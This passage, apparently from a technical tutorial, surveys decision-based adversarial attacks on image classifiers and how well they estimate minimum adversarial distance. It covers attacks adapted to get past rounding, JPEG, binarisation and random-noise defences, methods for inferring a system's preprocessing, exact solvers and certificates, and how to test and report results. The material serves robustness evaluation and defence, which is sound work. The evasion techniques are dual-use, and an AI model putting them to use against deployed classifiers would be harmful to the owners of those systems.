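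With coarse rounding or JPEG compression, by contrast, the adapted attack ended at a lower distortion than it did on the bare network. When pixels are rounded to 16 levels, changing a pixel just below a rounding threshold by about 1/255 can change its rounded value by 17/255. Many pixels in an ordinary photograph lie close to such a threshold, so an attacker can change the network's input a lot by changing the photograph slightly. The JPEG result may have the same explanation, because JPEG also rounds values after converting the picture into frequencies.

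These figures cast doubt on preprocessing as a defence. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) proposed cropping, JPEG compression and a reduction to 3 bits per value because they can remove small adversarial changes. These steps remove the changes made by an attack that doesn't account for them, but an attack that does can choose changes that survive. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* similarly reports that most defences that protect the resizing step failed against a decision-based attack on the resizing and the network together.

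An attacker can also find out which preprocessing a system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues start with the two nearly identical pictures described above, whose labels change easily. They guess a preprocessing step and alter both pictures in ways that this step would undo. If the guess is right, the labels never change. On models hosted by Hugging Face, identifying a common type of resizing took about 49 queries on average, and an arbitrary one took 632.

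### Black-and-white inputs

Binarisation is the most extreme form of rounding, turning every pixel fully black or fully white. Chen and colleagues placed it in front of the random forest mentioned earlier, while the attacks still submitted grey values. With a threshold of 0.1, the model labelled 96 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, but HopSkipJumpAttack got within an L2 distance of 3 for about 96 per cent of digits with only 1,000 queries. With a threshold of 0.5, which produced the results given earlier, accuracy fell slightly to 94.5 per cent, and the attack needed 25,000 queries to get that close for 99 per cent of digits.

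The threshold determines how much a pixel must change before the forest receives a different input. A black pixel has to rise by 0.1 in the first system and by 0.5 in the second. Within an L2 distance of 3, an attacker can therefore turn all 784 black pixels white in the first system, but only 36 in the second. The higher threshold produces a real increase in d.

Binarisation can also stall the Boundary Attack, which did much worse than HopSkipJumpAttack at the 0.5 threshold. The smallest change that turns a pixel white leaves it just above the threshold, where a random move is about as likely as not to push it back below. If the wrong label depends on ten such pixels, only about one sideways move in 1,000 keeps all ten white, however short the move is. This is the corner problem again, with one face for each pixel. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is the general inefficiency of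 random moves, and both may contribute.

### What one false label does

So far, the same picture has always received the same label. Some systems give random answers, because of errors in transmission, for example, or because the owner adds noise as a defence. The Boundary Attack queries each candidate once and trusts the answer, so a single false label can do lasting damage. Suppose 1 per cent of "tiger cat" pictures get the label "bus" by mistake:

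1. The attack is just outside the "tiger cat" region. A source step takes it inside, but the system returns "bus".
2. The attack accepts the new picture and records a lower distortion.
3. It draws its next candidates from around this picture. Many of them are also inside the region, where each query has another 1 per cent chance of a false "bus".
4. It never accepts a larger distortion, so it cannot undo the mistake. It can leave the region only if a sideways move happens to carry it back across the boundary.
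5. Most candidates now fail, so the attack shortens its steps and the run appears to converge.

If 200 candidates land on the wrong side and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false label, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Testing the sideways move separately gives some protection, because deep inside the region a step is accepted only if both the sideways move and the source step get false labels. This happens in only one step in 10,000, but a long run contains enough steps for it to happen repeatedly.

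The reported distortion can then fall below d, which is impossible for a picture that the system really misclassifies. The final picture is a slightly altered tiger cat that the system will label correctly in 99 of 100 further queries.

The attacker's goal affects how often this happens. Suppose a system with ten classes replaces 5 per cent of its labels with a random wrong one. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success, so 5 per cent of failed candidates look successful. A successful candidate looks like a failure only if the random label is the original class, which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time. In a targeted attack, a failed candidate looks successful only if the random label is the target class, which also happens about 0.6 per cent of the time. False acceptances are therefore much rarer than in an untargeted attack, and most errors are rejections of good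 candidates.

### Noise that makes good candidates fail

Rejecting a good candidate does less harm, because the attack stays where it is and can try again. If noise turns 5 per cent of successes into failures, the run mainly takes longer. The distortion floor rises when these failures are common enough to disrupt the step-size rule. For example, at most 50 per cent of sideways moves succeed on a flat boundary. If noise hides half of those successes, the measured rate cannot exceed 25 per cent, and a rule with a higher target will keep shortening δ until progress stops.

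Noise added to the input can cause both kinds of error. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) explains that decision-based attacks work close to the boundary, where slight noise can push a picture across and change its label. Suppose the system adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every value of a photograph. The total noise has an L2 length of about 7.8, but nearly all of it runs along the boundary, and the component perpendicular to a flat boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.02. If d is 0.12, the original picture is six standard deviations from the boundary and almost always keeps its correct label.

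Near the boundary, however, this noise hides the effect of each move. When r is 10 per cent above d, the best sideways move changes the picture's distance from the boundary by about 0.0000002, one hundred-thousandth of the noise, so a single label gives almost no information about whether the move was good. The attack keeps accepting moves that get a wrong label by chance, and it drifts inwards. At a distortion of 0.06, the system returns a wrong label only once in 740 queries. An attacker who wants a wrong label 95 per cent of the time must go 0.033 beyond the boundary, to a distance of about 0.153. The noise can therefore make the reported floor too low and raise the distance needed for a reliable attack.

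### Do randomised defences work?

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied this kind of input noise as a deliberate defence. Their main experiments use score-based attacks, which compare the scores of two nearby pictures. They prove that the noise reverses such a comparison with a probability of at most

2Lν√N / |h|,

where L limits how fast the score can change, ν is the standard deviation of the noise in each value, and h is the difference that the attacker is trying to detect. Longer test moves usually make h larger, so what matters is how large the defender's noise is compared with the attacker's moves. But very long moves also give a less accurate picture of the local slope.

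With the noise level ν at 0.02, the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on unaltered pictures fell from 74.9 to 73.0 per cent. Within a limit of 10,000 queries, the failure rate of the Bandit attack rose from 2 to 54 per cent, while that of the Square attack rose from 0 to only 10 per cent. The attackers could repeat each query up to ten times and average the answers, but this leaves fewer queries for the search. In a separate ImageNet test with a fixed number of queries, ten repeats cut Square's failure rate from 35 to 17 per cent but raised that of the NES attack from 76 to 78 per cent.

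Chen and colleagues attacked a related defence, region-based classification, using only the labels it returned. This defence classifies random points from a cube around the input and returns the majority label. The answer is stable except near the boundary, where HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search became unreliable. Stopping the search earlier, at a precision of 0.01 instead of about 0.00005, fixed this. With 2,000 queries, the attack then reached an L2 distance of 3 or less on 93 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 91 per cent on a network protected by defensive distillation, which only masks gradients. It converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary networks. Given enough queries, the Boundary Attack also performed about as well as gradient-based attacks under the L2 measure, so a majority vote seems to provide very little protection.

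### PopSkipJump

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted HopSkipJumpAttack to random labels. In each round, their attack:

1. searches the line between the current picture and the original, keeping a probability estimate of where the boundary lies, how sharply the label changes there and how noisy the answers are;
2. queries the point that should reduce its uncertainty most, and stops when further queries would save fewer than they cost;
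3. calculates how many test moves it needs to estimate the normal as accurately as HopSkipJumpAttack would without noise;
4. moves along the estimated normal.

If the system flips each label with probability p, step 3 needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many test moves. When p is 5 per cent, that is 23 per cent more. PopSkipJump also makes its test moves much longer, about half the current distortion on CIFAR-10. Longer moves make a noisy system's labels much more informative, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that lengthening the moves by several orders of magnitude hardly affected HopSkipJumpAttack on noise-free networks.

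The border distance allows a fair comparison of attacks. It is the distance from the original picture to the point where the original and adversarial classes are equally likely, measured along the line from the original through the attack's final picture. An attack therefore does not score better for a picture with small distortion that passed only because of a false label. Measuring the border distance requires the model's true probabilities, so researchers can use it but attackers cannot.

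The table shows the factor by which each attack's median border distance rose when the system replaced some labels with random wrong ones. The tests used 500 handwritten digits. "Three votes" means the attack sent every query three times and used the majority answer.

| Attack | Increase with 5% random labels | Increase with 10% | Median queries, no noise | Median queries, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
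| Boundary Attack | 34 times | 34 times | 27,560 | 27,561 |
| Boundary Attack, three votes | 32 times | 32 times | 82,665 | 82,716 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5 times | 6.0 times | 12,844 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJump, three votes | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 38,532 | 42,009 |
| PopSkipJump | 1.05 times | 1.08 times | 14,270 | 17,856 |

Noise harms the Boundary Attack most, although without noise it reached a border distance 25 per cent lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's, with about twice the queries. Taking a majority of three votes per decision only reduces the rate of false successes from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, which still allows up to 200 of them over some 27,500 decisions. Keeping the expected number below one could take nine votes per decision. HopSkipJumpAttack is less affected because it combines many labels into each estimate, so one wrong label in a batch changes the estimate little, though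 one in its binary search can still misdirect the attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested PopSkipJump on systems that add noise to the input, crop and resize it at random, or switch off random parts of the network. The attack's border distance stayed close to what HopSkipJumpAttack reached on the same networks without the defence. They conclude that these defences add almost no robustness against decision-based attacks. The measured distances support this well, but at high noise levels the attack could need a million queries. Random answers can therefore still protect a system that limits the number of queries. This also helps to reconcile the conclusion with the failures that Qin and colleagues measured at 10,000 queries.

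### How to re-test the final picture

Anyone who reports a distortion floor should first save the final image in a lossless format that the system accepts, reopen it and measure its distance from the original again. JPEG compression would change the pixel values further. Querying the model with the reopened image shows whether it is still adversarial after rounding.

If the model's answers may be random, the tester should submit the same picture many times and ignore the answers collected during the attack, since the attack kept the picture because those answers were favourable. If all of 59 fresh queries meet the attacker's goal, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the picture succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. If some fail, the tester can move the picture away from the original in small steps, repeat the test at each distance, and use another fresh batch of queries to confirm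 the first distance that passes. The tester should report the confirmed distance and the success rate that the test required.

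## What does a measured floor show about a model's robustness?

A distortion floor is only an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance d. An exact solver can show how far above d an attack stopped, but only on fairly small networks. On larger ones, the best available answer is usually a range from a proven lower bound to the distortion an attack reached.

### How exact solvers work

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network's scores are a linear function of the image, and finding the nearest misclassified image is a routine calculation. The solver therefore represents each unit's state as a variable that is either 0 or 1 and searches the combinations.

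The states of k units can combine in up to 2^k ways, so the solver first proves which units cannot change state within the distance being tested. In one digit network with 4,804 units, this left an average of only 121 undecided. The solver then took an average of 3.5 seconds per picture to determine whether an adversarial example existed within an L∞ distance of 0.1. In an adversarially trained network of the same design, 546 units remained undecided and the average time rose to 136 seconds.

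The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures. But the training method had made this network easy to verify, and the network misclassified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* notes that the solver is much slower on normally trained networks.

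Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in reasonable time as the network grows, so faster computers will not entirely remove this difficulty.

### A true value between two bounds

A certificate avoids the search through combinations by allowing each undecided unit a slightly larger range of outputs than it can produce. If the original class still scores highest for all outputs in these ranges, no adversarial example exists within the tested distance. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because the outputs that change the class may be ones the real network never produces. The largest distance that passes is a lower bound on d.

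Tjeng and colleagues report all three values for a digit-recognition network, counting how many of the 10,000 test pictures it gets wrong when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1. PGD, an iterative gradient attack, caused errors on 411. An earlier certificate could not rule out errors on 582, which left 171 pictures undecided. The exact solver found that 27 of these were vulnerable and 144 were safe, so the true total was 438.

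Without an exact solver, d can only be bounded between the certified distance and the attack distance. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports averages of 0.56 and 0.65 for these in one test on a small digit network, so the average d lay between those values. In another test the range was wider, from 0.49 to 0.74.

On small networks, d tends to be near the attack result, at the upper end of the range. In *CNN-Cert* (2018), certificates for a network with 20 units per layer were about half the exact distance, while the attack results were close to it. Tjeng and colleagues also found that the best L∞ certificate was less than half the exact distance. If larger networks behave the same way, most of the gap between certificates and strong attacks comes from loose certificates.

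### How close do gradient attacks come to the exact distance?

Carlini and colleagues ran their exact calculations on a network with about 20,000 weights. They used ten pictures of digits and targeted all nine other digits for each one. They measured distance in L∞ and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), and repeated the tests on an adversarially trained version of the network.

They conclude that the Carlini and Wagner attack often came within 6.6 to 13 per cent of the optimum. Their tables show average gaps of 6.3 to 12.3 per cent, excluding the L1 tests on the ordinary network, where the solver finished only 6 of 90 cases. The solver also tended to finish the easier cases. In the L∞ tests on the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the cases it finished and 0.063 for all 90.

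The same experiment measured how adversarial training changes d. In the 35 L∞ cases that the solver finished on both networks, the average exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165. Carlini and colleagues call this an average improvement of 423 per cent, but 0.165 is 4.2 times 0.039, an increase of about 320 per cent. The attack alone would have given almost the same ratio, 4.3, because it overestimated d by a similar proportion on both networks. An attack that never reaches d can therefore still compare two models fairly if it overestimates d by about the same proportion on each.

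Marro and Lombardi ran a larger test with about 2,250 pictures each from the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 18 networks with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters, some of them adversarially trained. For each picture, they compared the smallest L∞ distance found by any of seven attacks with the exact minimum from Tjeng and colleagues' solver. Depending on the attack settings, the attacks' average distance was 4.09 or 4.65 per cent above the exact one for digits and 2.04 or 2.21 per cent above it for CIFAR-10. The average R², which measures how closely the two sets of distances follow a straight line, was at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

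The pool of attacks did much better than any single attack. On digits, the pool's error was 4.1 per cent, while the best single attack was about 11 per cent above the exact distance. The Brendel and Bethge attack, a gradient method separate from the Boundary Attack, was 18.5 per cent above the exact distance, but removing this attack raised the pool's error to 6.8 per cent. A weaker attack can improve the pool if it succeeds on pictures where the others fail.

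### Do these results apply to the Boundary Attack?

Neither study tested the Boundary Attack or measured L2 distance. Just one attack in Marro and Lombardi's pool can work from labels alone, and it adds uniform random noise to the image. Used alone with the slower, more thorough settings, it found distances that averaged 414 per cent above the exact distance on digits and 1,207 per cent above it on CIFAR-10. Removing it from the pool did not change the average error. The pool's small errors are therefore evidence about gradient attacks and provide little evidence about decision-based ones.

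Even so, the noise results show that a poor estimate of d can be useful. On CIFAR-10, the noise distances were thirteen times too large, but they had an R² of 0.91 with the exact distances, so they separated robust pictures from fragile ones fairly well. On digits, R² was only 0.62. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack with a consistent error of 10 per cent would be almost as useful as an exact one, because a simple correction would remove the error. Nobody can correct the Boundary Attack's results this way until someone has compared them with exact distances.

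Applying the results to large models is also uncertain. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, over 300 times as many as the largest network in Marro and Lombardi's study, and far more layers. The solver also failed to settle 12 per cent of the digit cases and 16 per cent of the CIFAR-10 cases. The study excluded these cases, which may have been harder for the attacks too. The pool's error was somewhat larger on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones, and reached 8.8 per cent on one of them. Several strong gradient attacks can reasonably be expected to come fairly close to d on a large network without masked gradients, but these experiments don't show how close.

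### Comparing attacks on the same network

A second attack can put a lower bound on the Boundary Attack's error, even when d is unknown. The table compares the Boundary Attack's 2017 untargeted results with those of the best of three gradient attacks on each network. The median squared errors, s, come from Brendel and colleagues, and the last column converts their ratio to a ratio of L2 distances.

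| Network | Best gradient attack | Its median s | Boundary Attack, median s | Difference in L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 28% higher |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% lower |
| VGG-19 | DeepFool | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 24% higher |
| ResNet-50 | DeepFool | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 15% higher |
| Inception-v3 | DeepFool | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 12% higher |

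If the attacks used the same images, the Boundary Attack's median on digits was at least 28 per cent above the median d. The gap could be larger, since the Carlini and Wagner attack may not have reached d either. For the same reason, the two attacks' nearly equal results on CIFAR-10 don't show that either one reached d.

The large gap on digits more likely comes from local minima or collapsed step sizes than from slow convergence. These pictures have only 784 values, so on a flat boundary the excess over d would halve about every 1,300 queries. The local minima or collapsed step sizes may arise because most pixels in a digit are black and clipping cancels half of the random changes to them.

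### How to diagnose a flat curve

When a run stops improving, a tester can change one thing at a time and see whether the distortion falls further. The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding.

1. Re-test the final picture with fresh queries. If it no longer gets the required label, rounding or noise produced the reported distance, and the tester needs a confirmed picture before going on.
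2. Extend the query budget and change nothing else. On a flat boundary the excess over d halves about every 1.7N queries at best, so the extension should cover several times that number. A further fall means that the run was unfinished. If the curve stays flat, the step sizes may still have collapsed.
3. Reset δ and ε to larger values, starting from the current picture, and allow as many queries as in the extension. If the distortion now falls, the step-size rule had probably stopped the run. If it doesn't, the picture may be at a local minimum or at d.
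4. Restart from other inputs. If the runs end at different distances, all but the lowest ended above d. If they agree, they may have reached d or the same local minimum.
5. Run a gradient attack, if the model's gradients are available, and start the Boundary Attack from its result. A lower distance proves that the original floor was above d. If the gradient attack ends higher than the floor, the gradient attack has failed to find the best route, possibly because of gradient masking.
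6. Try a different label-only search, such as HopSkipJumpAttack or a search over small blocks. A lower result means that the first search was the obstacle. Agreement between searches that work differently makes it more likely that d is close.

A run's step sizes need checking even when the run is long. When Marro and Lombardi ran the Brendel and Bethge attack on CIFAR-10 with 200 iterations, it ended on average 51 per cent above the exact distance. With 5,000 iterations and a step setting one hundredth as large, it ended 509 per cent above. The shorter steps probably increased the final distance more than the extra iterations reduced it.

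Agreement among a few random restarts is weak evidence that no closer adversarial example exists. When Carlini and colleagues took random steps from the original image before running a gradient attack, the results hardly improved. When they instead took a small step towards the nearest adversarial example, which the solver had already found, the attack reached it.

### A worked diagnosis

As an invented example, suppose an untargeted run on a CIFAR-10 picture levels off at a distortion of 0.31 after 50,000 queries. The model always gives the same picture the same label, and a fresh query confirms that the final picture is misclassified, so d is at most 0.31.

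The tester adds another 50,000 queries, and the distortion falls only to 0.309. For a picture with 3,072 values and a flat boundary, that many queries are enough to halve the excess nearly ten times. If d were well below 0.31, an attack that was slow but still working should have reduced the distortion visibly, so more queries alone are unlikely to help.

Next, the tester resets δ and ε to 0.01. The distortion falls to 0.26 within 20,000 queries and levels off again, and a second reset has no effect. The step-size rule had probably stopped the first run, though a longer step may also have carried the picture past a small obstacle.

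Of five more runs from new starting pictures, four end at a distance near 0.26 and one at 0.22, so an adversarial picture closer than 0.26 exists, and 0.26 may be a local minimum. A gradient attack then reaches 0.19. Starting from the picture that attack found, the Boundary Attack lowers the distance to 0.185 and stops. HopSkipJumpAttack, run from several starting points, gets no lower than 0.19.

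Finally, a certificate proves that no adversarial picture exists within 0.06. The tester now knows that d lies between 0.06 and 0.185, so the original floor was at least 68 per cent too high. The agreement between the last three searches suggests that d is nearer to 0.185, but only an exact solver or a better certificate could confirm this.

### What medians and small budgets hide

A median describes the middle picture and is insensitive to the rest. If an attack gets stuck at ten times the right distance on the hardest 40 of 100 pictures, the median doesn't change, so it can hide the hard cases of targeted attacks. The mean does change, but a few failures can dominate it. If 99 runs end at 0.2 and one ends at 30, the mean is about 0.5, which describes none of the runs.

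A summary figure can also hide pictures that a defence has made more vulnerable. In the exact results of Carlini and colleagues, adversarial training raised the average distance more than fourfold but lowered d in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8 per cent on average. Finding such cases requires comparing the two networks picture by picture.

Plotting the percentage of pictures that the model still classifies correctly at each distance is more informative than testing at a single distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) shows pairs of defences whose curves cross, so that one is more accurate at the standard distance and the other at larger distances. A test at a single distance would not show that the ranking depends on the distance chosen.

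The query budget can also skew a ranking, because a model that slows the search will look robust in a short test even if its d is small. Nearest-pixel resizing, for example, slows the Boundary Attack but leaves d unchanged, so the resized system would look more robust than it is in a short comparison.

Stronger attacks also need a large enough query budget. When the budget rose from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, the attack ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers* improved on the paper's index of attack optimality for every training network listed. Under L1, the index rose by 1.6 percentage points on one network and 0.9 on another. Differences this small could still change the order of two models with similar results. Attacking each model at two or more budgets shows whether the ranking is stable.

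### Decision-based attacks and gradient masking

Brendel and colleagues argue that many defences make it hard to tell whether a model is robust or the attacks are too weak. One of their examples is a network whose training pushes its sigmoid units towards large positive or negative inputs, where their outputs level off and the gradients almost vanish. Gradient attacks then fail, as they do against defensive distillation, but the Boundary Attack can still work.

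A label-only attack is therefore a useful check on gradient attacks. If it finds a closer adversarial picture than a gradient attack with full access to the network, the gradient attack's result is not d. Masking is one possible cause, but not the only one. On the ordinary VGG-19 network, the Boundary Attack's median was below the Carlini and Wagner attack's but above DeepFool's, so the gradients were usable and one gradient attack did worse. A tester should therefore try several gradient attacks before attributing the gap to masking.

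This check can reveal misleading gradients but can't rule them out. If the label-only attack does no better than the gradient attack, the gradients may be sound, or both attacks may have failed. Failure of both is likely on large photographs when the label-only attack is allowed few queries.

Label-only attacks are also an inefficient way to measure robustness when more information is available. On ResNet-50, DeepFool, which uses gradients, did better than the Boundary Attack with a tiny fraction of the passes through the network. Class scores can help even without gradients. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests eight models against eleven attacks, none of which uses the target's gradients. Square Attack, which uses the scores, produced the lowest robust accuracy on five of the models. ADBA was the most effective label-only attack,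 but testing with label-only attacks alone would have made some models look more robust than they were.

An owner with access to the model should therefore use gradient attacks for the main measurement, a label-only attack to check for gradient masking, and a certificate where practical. An outside tester who sees only labels can still report an upper bound on d, but should not call that bound the model's robustness.

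### What to report with a floor

Readers can judge how close a floor may be to d if the report gives:

- the distance measure, the scale of the pixel values and the input size;
- the attacker's goal and how the tester chose the starting pictures;
- the attack's library and version, its settings, and the number of queries it actually used;
- the distortion curve and the values of δ and ε at the end of the run;
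- the results of any restarts, step-size resets and other attacks, including those that brought no improvement;
- the distances for all pictures, with failed runs included, and the result of the final re-test.

If a tester leaves out pictures for which the attack found no starting point, the remaining pictures may be easier to attack, which would make the model look less robust than it is. Counting the omitted pictures as robust can make the model look more robust than it is, because the search may have missed a starting point that exists.
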